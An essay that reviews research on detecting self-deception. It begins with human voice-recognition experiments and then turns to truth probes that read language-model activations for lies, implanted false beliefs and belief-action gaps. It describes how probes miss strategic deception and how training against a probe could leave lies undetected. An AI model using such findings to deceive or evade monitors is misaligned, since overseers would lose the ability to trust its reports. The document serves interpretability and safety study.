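In *Self-deception: A concept in search of a phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) set four demanding conditions for self-deception in their voice experiments. The person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one of them, and have a motive for being unaware of it.

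In Gur and Sackeim's first experiment, 60 students tried to identify recordings of their own and other people's voices. When students got a voice wrong, their skin conductance suggested that they had recognised it at some level. A liar would show the same mismatch, so Gur and Sackeim also used open and unobtrusive measures to check whether the students knew they had made mistakes, and apparently they didn't.

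The second experiment varied motive by having another 60 students first experience either success or failure. Those who had failed then misidentified their own voices more often, while those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often. Gur and Sackeim concluded that failure had given students a reason to avoid themselves.

In 1983, William Douglas and Keith Gibbins found similar reactions to acquaintances' voices. In a later reply, *Voice recognition and self-deception*, Gibbins and Douglas (1985) argued that the original study's data can be explained without self-deception. They reasoned that people have much less reason to avoid recognising an acquaintance's voice than their own, so a mismatch between what people say and how their skin responds doesn't have to come from a motive. Sackeim and Gur answered that their case also rested on the experiments that varied the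 motive.

Those experiments may have a simpler explanation. Failure may have made students more cautious about claiming a voice as their own, and success may have made them less cautious. Students who had failed would then deny their own voices more often. Those who had succeeded would more often claim a stranger's voice, which would explain the other half of the result if most of the errors about other people's voices were of this kind. Such a shift could well be motivated, but it requires only a change in how much evidence a student wants before saying "that's me", not a hidden belief.

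In *Flavors of self-deception*, Sackeim and Gur (1997) reply to Mele by asking how people can stop processing threatening information without recognising that it is threatening. Some part of them must register the threat, but that may not amount to believing it.

A bet disguised as a separate matching task could have helped here. Students could have chosen between a lottery with known odds and a prize that depended on whether two recordings came from the same speaker. One would be the recording they had denied was theirs, and the other a recording they knew was theirs. If they bet on a match, the recognition was guiding a choice, and it would be reasonable to call it a belief. If they bet against a match while their skin still responded, Mele's explanation would be more plausible. So if the original finding holds, a physiological test can catch a divided belief, but the skin response alone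 doesn't establish that the belief was divided.

### How a truth probe reads a language model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe is a simple formula that turns one of these lists into an estimate of whether the model treats a statement as true. A common version is

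score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)),

where the x's are the activations, the w's are weights and b is a constant. Researchers take statements that they know to be true or false, record the model's activations for each one, and have a computer find the weights that best separate the two groups. They then fix the weights and apply the formula to new statements. A score near 1 means that the activations resemble those for true statements in the training set.

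Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using the model's activations at the end of each statement. They checked that the probes also worked on other sets of simple statements before applying them to the claims they wanted to study. The training labels mark what is true, not what the model believes, so the method works only if the model knows most of the answers.

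Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published an early paper of this kind, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, in 2023. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested probes for strategic deception in a much larger model. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports their results as AUROC scores between 0.96 and 0.999. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

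### What the probes may have learned instead

A high score on one test doesn't show that a probe reads belief. Goldowsky-Dill's probes were trained on examples in which the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive, so they may have learned to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied probes of this type to a model's own answers in a game, and the probes did not consistently rank its actual lies above its honest answers.

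*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found a similar weakness in its baseline probe, which flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The paper also suggests that this probe may treat an honest answer as deceptive when the model is playing a role that calls for lying, such as a spokesperson protecting an aircraft maker's reputation.

Training a probe only on honest answers causes a different problem. When an honest model is asked for the capital of France, it answers "Paris", so the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same. A probe can learn to read either one. If the model later lies and answers "Lyon", a probe that learned to read the coming answer will score "Lyon" as true. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, when the model lied, probes trained on honest answers still read the truth in its middle layers and gave the opposite reading only in later layers. A researcher who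 looked only at a late layer could conclude that the model believed its own lie. The paper recommends including known lies in the training examples where they are available.

Other researchers have made the tests harder. Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of honest and dishonest answers for testing lie detectors, includes lies that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026) builds such cases by first finding out what a model believes. It asks a multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting and keeps the question only if the model gives the same answer every time. It then adds a hint that favours a different answer and asks up to 16 more times, to collect both answers that follow the hint and answers that don't. Both kinds of answer come from the same prompt, so a probe can't tell them apart just by detecting the hint.

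*Telling FIBS* concludes that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words. But it counts every answer that follows a hint as deceptive, even though the model might have taken the hint as evidence and honestly changed its belief.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses a similar standard. It defines a model's "default belief" as what the model consistently says in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant, with no incentive to lie, and tests whether probes can still find that belief while the model plays a character who denies the facts. The test excludes every question the model ordinarily answers falsely. This makes sense in a test for lies, but it removes the cases that matter for self-deception, in which the model is sincere but wrong. A probe could therefore get a perfect score without being tested on any of them.

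### Errors that a probe finds and the model never mentions

A probe can also find information that a model's statements leave out. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems. In some problems, they replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, such as 3 + 3 instead of 3 × 3, and carried the mistake through the later steps.

Goel and colleagues tested five set-ups, and in each one a probe distinguished conversations containing a mistake from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. It also worked on kinds of mistake that were missing from its training examples, scoring above 0.91 on each. The models' replies contained almost no sign of the mistakes. The four models without extended reasoning never hedged, and the one with it hedged 1% to 2% of the time. When the researchers asked for confidence scores, nearly all were at one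 extreme or the other, and answers with high scores were wrong about as often as those with low scores.

The same probe couldn't predict whether a mistake would spoil the final answer, which counts against saying that the models knew about the mistakes and kept quiet. Its AUROC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. Regenerating the wrong step reduced how often the probe raised an alarm, from nearly always to about a third of the time, without a matching improvement in accuracy. Goel and colleagues therefore claim only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it.

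The students' skin responses posed the same difficulty. The network contains a signal that something is wrong, but nothing shows that this signal amounts to a belief about the answer. It might have helped to let the models bet points on their answers or spend points to recheck an earlier step. A model that spent points on rechecks mainly when there was a mistake would be using the information that its confidence scores left out.

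### False facts that models came to believe

To test how a probe responds to a sincere false belief, researchers need a model that has one. Slocum and colleagues created such beliefs by training a large model on thousands of invented documents written as if a false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For comparison, they put similar claims in the model's instructions.

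Some of the tests of belief were tasks that depended on a claim without asking about it. These tasks resemble disguised bets, although the model had nothing at stake. For example, a model trained on a false claim about cake might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the training and the instructions usually led models to act on the false claim.

The difference appeared when Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. Models with the claim in their instructions often abandoned it, while models trained on it mostly kept it. The trained models were less consistent on claims that contradict basic science. One used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. That looks more like a divided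 belief than a fully adopted one, although the model had been given no reason to prefer the false law.

The standard truth probes classified most of the false claims as true and the original facts as false. They did so even for claims that appeared only in the instructions, although the model later dropped those claims when challenged. A probe can therefore show that a model currently treats a claim as true, but not how firmly the model believes it.

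Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They implanted 20 true and 20 false claims, added 20 subjects they had left alone, then trained probes on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

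Even where the stricter probes succeeded, the model may have believed the claim, because the probes relied partly on signs of how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise. The method also needs other false beliefs that arose in the same way and that researchers have already labelled, and someone looking for self-deception in a model would rarely have these.

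Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different readout, which translates a model's middle-layer activations into the words they point towards and measures how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" come up. In an ordinary model, these words came up when it processed a false claim. In a model trained on one false claim, they still came up for other false claims but not for that one. Haralambiev similarly reports that probes caught a model that acted against its own view of what was helpful, but mostly missed one trained towards a view that justified the same behaviour.

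Strictly speaking, the implanted facts are honest errors, because the models had misleading evidence and no motive. But a detector that looks for conflict does not detect where a belief came from, so it should also have failed to flag the same belief if a motive had produced it.

### Beliefs that a probe can read but choices ignore

Most of these experiments compared a model's internal state with what it said, but *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with what the model did. The model, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal in a small maze. At every step, it saw the whole map and chose to move left, right, up or down.

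Okcu and colleagues trained probes to read the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it seemed to value each situation. They then calculated

gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move,

using the probes' readings as the model's belief. To take an invented example, suppose that the probes put an 80% chance on the model being in cell A and 20% on cell B. Moving up is worth 3 from A and 1 from B, which averages 2.6. Moving left is worth 2 from either. If the model moves left, the gap is 0.6.

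Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the model's choices and its decoded beliefs was 0.467 when the researchers made it choose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the decoded beliefs also became less precise. In situations that were not in their training data, the probes identified the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it.

How much the gap fell is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values as well as the beliefs. Before the model reasoned, those values predicted only 29.2% of its moves in new situations, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. After it reasoned, they predicted 45.2%, so better estimates of the model's values may account for some of the fall.

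Other results don't depend on those estimates. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it. They also asked the model about its surroundings at many points during its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times between these points, but at least one of its six reports switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. So the model usually changed its preferred move without correcting a mistaken belief about the maze.

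The researchers also tried to change the model's choice directly. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct, it switched at least 90% of the time unless it was already more than 95% sure. They then pushed the activations that showed how settled the choice was towards a particular move. This worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push. Other kinds of edit might work better, but a probe can evidently read some information that doesn't control what the model does.

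A divided belief requires an accurate belief that guides some of the agent's choices, so if a probe finds the truth somewhere in a model whose answers contradict it, researchers still need to find a choice that depends on it. Bets have better support than probes on this point, at least in capable models. Smolin and Wilder fitted their account of belief using two ways of presenting a decision, and it still predicted the strongest models' choices when the decision was presented in a third way. But those models had no motive to keep a belief out of their answers.

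### Four instruments compared

The table shows the expected result from an internal detector and three tests of revealed belief for each of the four states of mind. After each result, it shows whether that expectation rests mainly on data or on argument.

| State of mind | Internal detector | Disguised bet | Higher stakes | Randomised motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | Finds a conflict, if it reads belief and not just instructions or wording. **Data** from models | Reveals the accurate belief. **Argument**; the trust-game data have other explanations | Makes direct answers more honest once payment exceeds what the lie is worth. **Some data** from political surveys, where many people were only guessing | Inflates public claims more than private paid answers. **Data** from the Munich interviews |
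| Divided belief | Finds a conflict but can't distinguish it from a lie. **Disputed data** from voice recognition | Reveals the accurate belief, unless the choice feels like an admission. **Argument** | Makes direct answers more accurate. **Argument** | Shifts statements more than disguised bets. **Argument** |
| Fully adopted belief | Finds no conflict. **Data** from implanted facts, which had no motive behind them | Matches the statement. **Data** from implanted facts | Leaves the distortion in place if the person can't reopen the question. **Argument**; many biases persist, but the beliefs may be divided | Shifts statements and bets together. **Data** for openly paid answers, **argument** for disguised bets |
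| Honest error | Finds no conflict. **Data** from implanted facts | Matches the statement. **Data** from implanted facts | Helps only if it leads to better evidence. **Argument** | Produces no difference between the groups. **Argument**, from the design itself |

The row for divided belief is based on the least data. Divided belief is also the state of mind that internal detectors and bets are both supposed to reveal, and the one philosophers have argued about most.

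### When the instruments disagree

**A bet can catch self-deception that a probe misses.** Suppose training has rewarded a purchasing model for placing orders with a certain company. The model says there is a 90% chance that the company will deliver on time. A probe trained only on honest answers scores this statement as true, because it has learned to detect what the model is about to say. In separate conversations, the model can rent a spare warehouse for 1 point, and it loses 5 points if a delivery is late and it has no warehouse. Renting is worthwhile if the chance of a late delivery is above 20%. The model rents in 85 out of 100 conversations about this company, but in only 10 out of 100 about other companies that it also rates at 90%.

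The choices suggest that the model trusts this company less than it says, and the probe did not detect the difference. The model could be lying or have a divided belief. Researchers could check the probe by asking the model to tell some lies and seeing whether the probe scores those as true too. This case has not been tested, since none of the probe experiments above also offered the model a disguised bet on the same statement.

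A working probe could detect some doubts that a bet would miss. A follower of Harold Camping who had secret doubts might still have turned down the $500 to avoid admitting them to herself, and her bet would then have hidden an accurate belief. A detector that could read doubt would find it without asking her to choose anything, but no one has shown that any existing physiological test can do this.

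In the maze data, someone who saw only the model walk into a wall would infer that it thought the way was clear. In the three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, asking the model would have corrected this mistake without a probe. Asking would have helped because it provides a second measure that doesn't depend on how the model chose its moves.

Suppose Dana fully believes the 50% that she bet on, and now says 50% too. Her statement would match her bet, and a perfect detector would also read 50%, so neither method would catch any self-deception. The 20-point gap between her and her colleagues would show up only in a comparison with people who lacked her motive.

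A probe could still help in that comparison if researchers used it to measure belief instead of to look for conflict. Take the two copies of the purchasing model, where a coin toss decides which conclusion about each company is rewarded in each copy. For one company, a probe might read an 80% belief that the company is reliable in the copy rewarded for that conclusion, and 60% in the other. Both copies could be sincere. If the difference favored the rewarded conclusion across many companies and several training runs, it would show that the reward had changed what the probe reads, even if neither copy showed any conflict.

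Comparing a probe's scores across two copies of a model works only if the scores mean the same thing in both. Training can change how a model represents a statement as well as whether the model believes it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* recommends applying one fixed probe to every condition, fitting a separate probe to each condition, and reporting both sets of results. If they disagree, the apparent change in belief may only be a change in how the model represents the statement.

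The researchers would also have to keep the probe and any bets out of training. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on false claims in its prompt without mentioning where the claims came from. Its belief scores rose, but the two warn that it may only have learned to stop mentioning the source. Similarly, a developer who rewarded a model for never disagreeing with a truth probe could end up with a model that has stopped lying, one that believes its own excuses, or one whose lies the probe no longer detects, and the probe would give the same reading for all three.
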